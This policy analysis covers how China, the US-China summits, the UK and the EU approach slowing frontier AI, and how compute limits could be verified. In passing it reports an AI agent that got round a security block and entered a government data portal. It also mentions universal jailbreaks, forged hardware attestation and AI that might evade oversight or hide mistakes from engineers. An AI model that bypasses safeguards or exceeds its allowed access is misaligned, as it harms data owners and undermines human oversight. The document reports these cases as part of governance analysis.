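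Legislation has moved more slowly. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes its first article on AI. Zhang Linghan explains in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* that the article supports basic research and key technologies and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law, according to The Straits Times. Whether that law covers training and internal use will be strong evidence of how seriously Beijing takes its own warning about self-improvement.

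The gaps in the law matter less in China than they would in the United States, because Chinese officials can act without a specific statute. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public two days before what would have been the largest share sale in history. If Xi decided that a training run was too dangerous, a Chinese company would be very unlikely to sue to continue it. No public evidence shows that Beijing has stopped a frontier training run in this way.

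### Would Beijing bargain?

China specialists disagree about what Beijing wants from its talk of safety. Some think it would discuss real limits if Washington eased its chip controls. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*: if the United States wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lee did not predict that China would accept a trade, but her question explains why Beijing might refuse to discuss the pace of AI development separately from chip controls.

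Several Chinese statements fit this reading. The Global Times objected to delaying negotiations until China had been weakened, and Chen's list of AI risks included foreign technology controls alongside cyberattacks. Some Chinese academics are also interested in cooperation. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues, 2026), Xiao argued that China and the United States should not neglect AI safety as a subject for cooperation. Her centre at Tsinghua University had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks.

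No Chinese official is known to have offered to slow AI development in return for looser US export controls on chips. Looser controls may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. The H20 was deliberately weakened, so Beijing might value unrestricted access to the best chips more highly. But the episode suggests that Beijing will accept some delay to become more self-reliant. The trade would be awkward for Washington too, because it would be giving China computing power in exchange for a promise not to make full use of it.

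Sceptics think the safety language mainly serves diplomacy, by letting China present itself as the responsible power and court developing countries while American leaders dismiss the danger. In July 2026 a reporter from China's state broadcaster asked about the suspicion that China was using the Shanghai conference to win support from the Global South (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026). China gives up little by making the proposals, because none of them would limit its own training. Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slowdown either, as Mint notes, so the government is under no pressure from its industry to restrain them.

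The wish to impress foreigners explains China's speeches better than its regulations. TC260 wrote about loss of control in 2024, long before the American companies made it a diplomatic issue, and addressed its advice to Chinese developers. Impressing foreigners is also an unlikely reason to draft a compulsory standard for agents, given the effort involved.

A third explanation, which seems to fit more of the evidence, is that Chinese officials may sincerely fear loss of control but see no reason to slow down because they expect supervision to keep up. The Standard reports that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. If so, chip concessions alone would not get Beijing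 to slow down. Someone would also have to convince Chinese officials that supervision might fail.

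## What have the United States and China agreed between them?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both governments confirm that they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. American officials say the two leaders also agreed on a human role in military decisions and on "joint guardrails", but neither government is known to have published a text on these two points. None of these items limits what either country may develop.

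| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to the treasury secretary | Not in any written statement |
| Joint guardrails | Agreed in principle in Shenzhen, according to Trump | Xi called for coordination on safety risks, with no known mention of guardrails |

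### Beijing, May

Official talks on AI between the two countries began under President Biden. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) dates the first session, in Geneva, to 14 May 2024. Officials there discussed technological risks and global governance. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry said that he and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a dialogue, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments'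 accounts of the whole meeting and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

Over the summer, each side seemed to think the other needed the talks more. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. A week before Xi flew to Washington, PBS News wrote in the headline of *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) that the two countries "each see the other as the problem".

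### Washington, September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng prepared the AI agreement at trade talks in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's report, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered the subject in one sentence.

On the morning of the summit, Trump played down what it might produce, saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). He was only partly right about China. At the White House that day, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Financial Express' *US-China talks*). China's official account, summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), proposed working together to prevent misuse. But Xi is not reported to have asked for slower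 development, so the two leaders did not disagree on pace.

Both governments announced the outcome after the summit. The American announcement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, described a dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a channel for incidents. It also recorded an agreement to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for "applicable technologies". The Chinese accounts continued to use "AI". The Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability* (part of China Watch, a paid supplement from the state-owned *China Daily*) reports on China's list of eight outcomes and mentions "an artificial intelligence dialogue". The difference is harmless while the two sides are only talking, but a treaty would need a shared definition.

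CCTV News described the incident channel as an important breakthrough that turned May's agreement in principle into a regular, institutional arrangement. The announcement gave few details of how the channel would work, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of incident would qualify or what each side would tell the other. It also isn't certain that the channel is open. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News by early October that he understood it was already running, but in November Bessent was still describing an agreement to establish one.

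Several people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, in an interview with CCTV News. The red telephone was really a telegraph link, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they could reach each other. The comparison is good because the link helped leaders avoid misunderstandings but did not limit either side's weapons.

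Governments using the Cold War hotline mostly knew what their own forces had done, but a government using an AI hotline may not know what a private company's agents have done. In June an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data met a security block, found a way round it and entered a government data portal. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have used the hotline to explain the break-in until OpenAI had noticed it and reported it. The hotline therefore depends on each government making its own developers report incidents quickly, and the United States has no general federal law requiring them to.

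CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

### Bessent's speech, 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue in a speech in New York nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" on how to test advanced models ahead of release and how to keep people in charge of the technology. He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

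Exchanging testing methods could be useful. If Chinese and American evaluators used similar tests for hacking ability, for example, they could at least agree on which models were dangerous, and any later agreement based on capability would need that. Bessent spoke of sharing methods, but he did not say that either country would share its results, let the other test its models, or hold back a model that failed. He made no commitment to slow development, and warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

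### Shenzhen, 19 November

The leaders met for about an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. According to Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said something similar in September.

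Bessent made the military understanding public the next day in comments to the television channel CNBC. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Those two phrases describe different rules. The first covers every military decision made with AI, down to a drone choosing where to fly, and the second covers only the large ones. Bessent then used the narrower version, saying that no major operation should start without a human involved. Either rule would go further than the Lima statement, which was about nuclear weapons. But the White House published the Lima statement at the time, and Chinese state media still cite it. The new understanding did not appear in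 any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). China may well have agreed to it, since Xi often calls for human control, but so far the evidence is one American official's description.

The word "involved" is also vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. CCTV News retold a CNN report of a similar case, in which a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst misidentified a merchant ship's cargo and the military believed the ship was carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board when an officer rechecked the report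 and found that AI had helped to write it. The incident would have complied with the rule because humans were involved throughout.

Even a precise version of the understanding would restrict what armed forces do with AI but leave developers free to build more capable models. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and argued in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

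On the same day, Trump told reporters at the White House, "We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us," after remarking that super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's report from Reuters.

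Trump's words support only a shared intention to set minimum guardrails, although some coverage has reported this as an agreement on them. It was still a change for him. Eight weeks earlier he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and the day before the briefing he had told the APEC leaders that America opposed "globalist regulation".

### What the agreements leave out

All of this is at step 1 on the scale of restriction. The incident channel could become a duty to disclose, which is step 2, if the two governments defined the incidents and promised to report them. To slow AI development together, they would also have to agree on at least three further things:

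- a shared threshold, in computing power or capability;
- a limit on what developers may train or use above it;
- a way for each country to check on the other, including inspections.

Neither government is known to have proposed any of these to the other. They also haven't said what would happen if one of them broke its commitment on military AI.

The leaders expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reports about the meeting mention the unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By early December neither government had announced an AI agreement for Miami. The joint guardrails would be an obvious subject, but George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to make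 progress on than AI or chips, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy.

### Could either country check that the other had slowed down?

If Trump and Xi did agree to a limit, each would worry that the other was secretly training a forbidden model, so each would want a way to verify compliance. How hard verification is depends mostly on how much computing power a violation needs.

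Take a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. A run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would then need:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the whole run would use about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so a cheating developer with better hardware would be harder to detect. A 40-megawatt run is too big to hide in a small building, but it is an ordinary size for a commercial data centre, and a developer can split a run between sites, as Google did with its first Gemini models.

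**Power use.** Outsiders can already estimate a large data centre's capacity. Epoch AI began publishing such estimates in 2025, using satellite images of cooling equipment along with building permits and other public records. This works well for the giant sites where companies train frontier models. The estimates show how much computing a site could do but very little about what it is doing, because a data centre serving customers looks much the same from above as one training a new model.

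**Chip counts.** Counting new chips is fairly practical, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Chips already in circulation are harder to count. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could carry out nearly five of the runs above at once. China also makes its own chips, so an American count would depend on access to Chinese factories.

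A server at a known location can help to verify where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built opt-in software that works along these lines. Such software would help to verify the location of declared chips but not hidden ones, which would not reply.

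Inspectors could visit declared sites, compare chips' serial numbers with a register and check that idle chips were switched off. This needs no new technology, but permission would be difficult to get because an inspector with enough access to check a training run might also be able to steal the model. Inspectors can also only visit sites they know about, so states would still rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret ones.

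**Workload attestation.** The chip, or a device attached to it, keeps a tamper-proof record of what it has computed. An inspector could then confirm that a data centre was running an old model rather than training a new one, ideally without seeing the model itself. This is the least mature method and the one that a detailed agreement would need most. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a team led from Georgia Tech used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from the security features of modern processors, then used the keys to forge proofs that a system was running securely. The attack requires physical access to the machine. That risk may be acceptable to a bank renting computers from a reputable company, but under a treaty the party suspected of cheating would have physical access to the machines being inspected.

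Researchers disagree about how much of this is ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could eventually check each other through six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A state would have to defeat several layers at once to cheat. But they warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

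The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence, is more optimistic about starting now. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. They argued that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accepted that the political will did not exist. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold. About 290 H100 chips could exceed that limit in 100 days while using only as much electricity as a large office building, so satellites would not help in detecting them. The treaty would therefore require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about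 five years to reach the limit.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. A strict treaty can be easier to verify than a mild one, because checking that a machine is off is simpler than checking what it is computing. But a strict treaty also puts much more of the world's computing under supervision. Any fixed limit would weaken over time as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

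By this standard, the measures that American companies proposed in November would be hard to extend to China. A delay in releasing a model is easy to observe. A stop to the largest training runs could probably be partly verified with today's methods if both sides declared their data centres and allowed visits. Amodei's waiting period would be much harder to verify, because a foreign inspector would have to tell whether a finished model was writing code for a customer or for its own successor, and both tasks would use the same chips and electricity.

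The employees' letter of July 2026 asked Washington to help develop the tools for pacing AI, which suggests that many people inside the laboratories don't think the existing tools are good enough. The two governments could work on better ones without first agreeing to slow anything down. For example, they could jointly test monitoring equipment at one data centre with nothing secret in it. Neither government is known to have suggested this for the dialogue.

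## How far has the United Kingdom moved towards restraint?

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister since July 2026, warns about AI much more strongly than his predecessor, Keir Starmer, did. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was near a tipping point and that humans must always control AI. He did not ask anyone to develop it more slowly. Britain has no law on frontier AI, not even disclosure duties like those in California and the European Union, and ministers have no power designed to stop a training run.

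### The bill that never came

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The King's Speech two weeks later, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but named no AI bill. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed their AI bill by at least another year to write a broader one that also covered copyright.

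Starmer's priority was growth. His government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 had 50 recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for research by 2030 and special zones where companies could build data centres faster. The government agreed to take all 50 forward.

A month later, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The same announcement included a government partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tested, on using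 AI to help the economy.

The institute's new name changed less than it seemed to. Kyle said that its work would stay the same, and he still wanted its scientists to study how AI could undermine human control. But he justified this commercially, arguing that businesses would only use AI they trusted, so security would help growth. A minister who expects safety and growth to go together has little reason to slow development down.

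By December 2025 Labour had been in office for 17 months without introducing the bill. LabourList, a news site for the party's supporters, published a call to go well beyond the manifesto by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal (step 6), with AISI as the regulator. That would be a big change for AISI, a research body without enforcement powers. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and they might show less to an inspector who could prosecute them. But a regulator could demand access from a company that refused.

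### What parliamentarians asked for

Much of the pressure on ministers came from the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber. In January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. In a parliamentary question, he cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about future autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026).

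Later that month the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, began her reply by saying that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Superintelligence is hard to define in law, as Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress shows. Doubt about whether it is possible is a weaker reason not to ban it. If nobody can build it, a ban would do little harm beyond the expense of enforcement and the loss of any harmless research that a loose definition covered. But if it can be built, a government that waits for the debate to end could legislate too late.

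Other parliamentarians wanted a wider law. In June the Conservative peer Lord Holmes pressed the government on the case for a bill covering AI in every sector (Hansard, 2026). On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, a government update on AI had listed no frontier bill. Ministers could meet the committee's request without slowing frontier development, since a comprehensive bill might deal mainly with how employers, police forces and public services use AI.

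The Labour MP Alex Sobel went furthest, planning to introduce an AI Security Bill in September that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The campaign group ControlAI supported the bill. Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without the government's help, and Burnham's government had just rejected a much milder proposal.

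### The power that ministers refused

The milder proposal was an emergency off switch. It began in May 2026 as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting essential services from cyberattack. ControlAI backed this proposal too, as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported. The text, by Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, had 11 other sponsors, including Labour and Conservative MPs. It would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, given reasonable grounds to believe three things:

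1. Something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
2. An AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to the problem.
3. The problem posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have had to hold regular exercises and install the equipment needed to obey an order. Operators could have gone to the High Court if officials used force to close their premises or switch off their systems.

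This is a narrow form of halt power (step 4). It would cover only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the providers of essential services, so a model that a company used only internally, for example to build its successor, would not qualify. Closing a data centre would also stop any training inside it, but only as a side effect of responding to an emergency that some other system had caused. Sobel's clause therefore resembles Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act more than the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials act before an incident.

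MPs debated the clause on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), but it did not become part of the bill. In early September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords. He said the security services and regulators had no specific legal mechanism to compel a shutdown.

The government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on Friday 11 September, the day before Amodei published his first pacing essay. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). The spokesperson said companies were responsible for making their products safe. Officials added that they were considering whether more targeted measures were needed,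 and that any such measures would have to be proportionate.

The government was right about development, because American companies do most of their training outside Britain, where a British minister's order has no force. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about superintelligence, agreed that a national switch would do little. "You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US," he said, as quoted in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A British switch would also fail against many attacks. For example, closing every data centre in London would not stop AI agents on foreign servers from breaking into a British hospital's computers.

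But Clement-Jones had proposed the power as a "vital safety net" for critical infrastructure, not as a way to prevent companies abroad from building models. In its reply, the government did not address cases where a dangerous system is running in a British data centre or a power company has connected one to its controls. In those cases, an order to disconnect the system could help even if the same model remained available in France.

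Ministers could have made better objections. A data centre may hold hospital records and payment systems along with an AI model, so closing it could cause the disruption that the power is meant to prevent. An attack might also spread in minutes, before a minister has the evidence to act. These are good reasons to make the power narrow and to practise using it, as Sobel's clause required, but weaker reasons not to have it at all.

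The government's reasoning would also rule out almost any national limit on AI, because each country can argue that development will continue in the others. Trump says much the same about China. The usual solution is for countries to restrict AI together, which is roughly what Burnham proposed eleven weeks later. But to carry out an agreement to restrict dangerous models, a British government would need the power to restrict them at home, and this government had just declined to create such a power even for emergencies.

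### What Burnham said on 30 November

Burnham had begun to treat AI more seriously by the time of the refusal. He had given Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat at the Cabinet table, and two days before the refusal he told MPs that AI posed risks to national security. In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers.

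He gave his fullest account of the danger to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister several times a year. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, summarised his evidence. AI companies might be approaching the point at which their systems could improve themselves with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wanted countries to agree urgently on four guardrails:

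1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to realise AI's benefits and manage its risks. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. He accepted that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI is therefore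 due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026.

None of the four guardrails limits how fast capabilities may grow, how much computing power a developer may use or which models it may train. The second and third would be step 2 measures if governments made them compulsory, but so far Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, which keeps Britain at step 1. Two days before the hearing, he asked Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis how worried they were about the pace of progress. He is not reported to have endorsed Amodei's waiting period for new models or any other way of slowing development.

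His request for human control could still prove demanding. He said Britain would seek human control "at every level" of AI development, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Suppose a company was about to let a model design its successor, and nobody could show that people would still understand and control the result. If humans must *always* retain control, the company would have to wait until somebody could show this. Applied strictly, the principle would work much like the capability thresholds that Amodei prefers.

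The principle of human control could also mean very little. A company might say that humans are in control because an employee can press a stop button, even if that employee cannot follow what the model is doing. Xi Jinping uses nearly the same words as Burnham, and China has set no limit on training. How much the principle restricts will depend on who decides whether control is adequate and what happens when it isn't. Under the first guardrail, people should be able to intervene, but Burnham has not said whether "people" means developers or governments.

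### The AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham based his warning on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, by AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The government published it on the day of the hearing. Its main conclusion was that, if AI development stayed "on the current course", models might gain new abilities faster than people learned to supervise and control them. The directors said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain". They also thought AI self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models.

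The letter's assessment of safety methods was more pessimistic. Current techniques had "significant limitations", and there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as The Straits Times quoted it. This does not prove that they will fail, but the people who want to build the more capable systems would normally have to supply evidence that the techniques will work, as an aircraft maker does before a new plane carries passengers.

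AISI had sounded more optimistic a year earlier. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, found that safeguards were improving. AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models, but several hours in the next. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* referred to "huge strides".

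The two assessments are compatible. A jailbreak test measures how hard it is for a person to make a current model misbehave, while the letter mainly concerns whether people can control much stronger models that may act on their own. Progress on the first problem may do little for the second. For example, a model could refuse every request for help making a bioweapon and still hide mistakes from the engineers who use it to write code.

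AISI's figures on cyber tasks help to explain its concern. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of task AI could complete without help was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The difference over a year is large:

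- doubling every eight months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times longer
- doubling every five months: 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times longer

If the faster rate held, AI could manage cyber tasks more than five times as long by the time G20 leaders met in November 2027. These figures measure hacking, where success is easy to check and companies have put in a lot of effort. They do not directly show how close AI is to doing research without people, which may be one reason the directors were so uncertain.

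De Zoete and Burnikell's phrase "on the current course" leaves open two ways to avoid the problem. Governments and companies could speed up work on oversight or slow the growth of capabilities. Burnham chose the first. The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Much of this money will go on defending Britain against AI-assisted attacks, which may well be worthwhile but is a different job from working out how to control a more capable model.

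### Could a minister stop a training run?

No British law gives ministers a general power over the training of AI models. A government that wanted to restrict training would have to use a power created for another purpose, as the US government did with export controls.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the most far-reaching law the government might use to restrain AI. It lets the government make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities or allow property to be taken or destroyed. The government can use this power only if an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security has happened, is happening or is about to happen. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days, though the government can make new ones.

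Ministers could perhaps use the act to shut down a British data centre during a catastrophe. A training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months would be much harder to describe as an emergency about to happen. The government did not use the act's emergency powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on other laws.

Other laws are less useful for restraining AI development. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the purchase of a sensitive company, including an AI developer, but it does not regulate what a company does with computers it already owns. The Information Commissioner can stop a developer from processing personal data unlawfully, but this power has the same limits as the power Italy's regulator used against ChatGPT.

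Parliament had not passed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill when Burnham spoke. Part 4 would let a minister give directions to regulated operators, including data centres above a certain size, in the interests of national security, according to Westminster Brief. A minister might use this power to make a data centre isolate a system that was attacking a British network. The power probably would not cover an AI model that had attacked nobody, because the bill is about the security of networks and information systems. The bill would also require regulated operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which would help with Burnham's second guardrail, but it would not place a general duty on frontier developers to report dangerous behaviour by their own models.

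In August 2026 Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that would add AI products and services to the digital services the bill regulates. They described it as a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain a definition. Even if the government had accepted it, developers would have had to protect their services from attack but would have faced no limit on how capable a model could be.

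### What Britain can bargain with

Britain has one leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, based in London. Parliament could place duties on its British staff and offices. But its American owner, Google, can train models in data centres around the world, so a strict British law might only lead Google to move sensitive work elsewhere. A modest law, such as one requiring incident reports, would be unlikely to do that, since Google has to meet similar duties in Europe and California.

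Access to British customers gives ministers a little more bargaining power. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Most companies would probably accept that to keep a rich market. They would be less likely to delay a frontier model worldwide at Britain's request, since they could still sell it everywhere else.

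Britain also depends heavily on the companies and the government it would be trying to influence. According to Hansard, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said in the June debate that Amazon and Microsoft had 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. She also mentioned the US government's decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. If a dispute cut British users off from American AI, Britain would almost certainly suffer more than the United States.

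Expertise is a better source of influence. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and shares its findings with allied governments. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. In mid-2026 it extended its partnership with Australia's institute and published a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI. Burnham has now offered the institute's help to other countries. A government with few specialists might adopt a British test because designing a better one would take years. If enough governments did so, a company that failed the test would find it hard to dismiss the result as only Britain's opinion.

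This influence depends on access that companies can restrict, since no British law requires them to grant it. AISI can tell a developer that its safeguards are inadequate, but it can't make the developer wait. Burnham could change that by requiring frontier developers that operate in Britain to submit their models for testing. This would keep part of the 2024 manifesto promise and make it easier to ask other G20 members to do the same.

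The G20 is useful because both the United States and China belong to it, but its declarations are not binding and its members usually work by consensus. They can go ahead without one country, as they did in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and the others adopted a declaration. But an AI compact without the United States would leave out the country whose companies lead the field. Trump had rejected "globalist regulation" of AI only eleven days before Burnham spoke. The easiest compact for him to sign would affirm human control and encourage voluntary testing, while letting every developer continue at its present speed.

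## Can the European Union stop a frontier model, and does it want to?

In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that self-improving AI should slow down, a stronger statement than Trump, Xi or Burnham has made. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, which is the EU's executive, has been able to order a dangerous model off the European market. But that power barely applies to a model that an American company trains in the United States and uses only internally. And most of what European governments have discussed since September would bring more AI to Europe sooner.

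### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules on AI models for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Technical evaluations can establish this, and the law presumes it once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, though a company may argue that its model is an exception.

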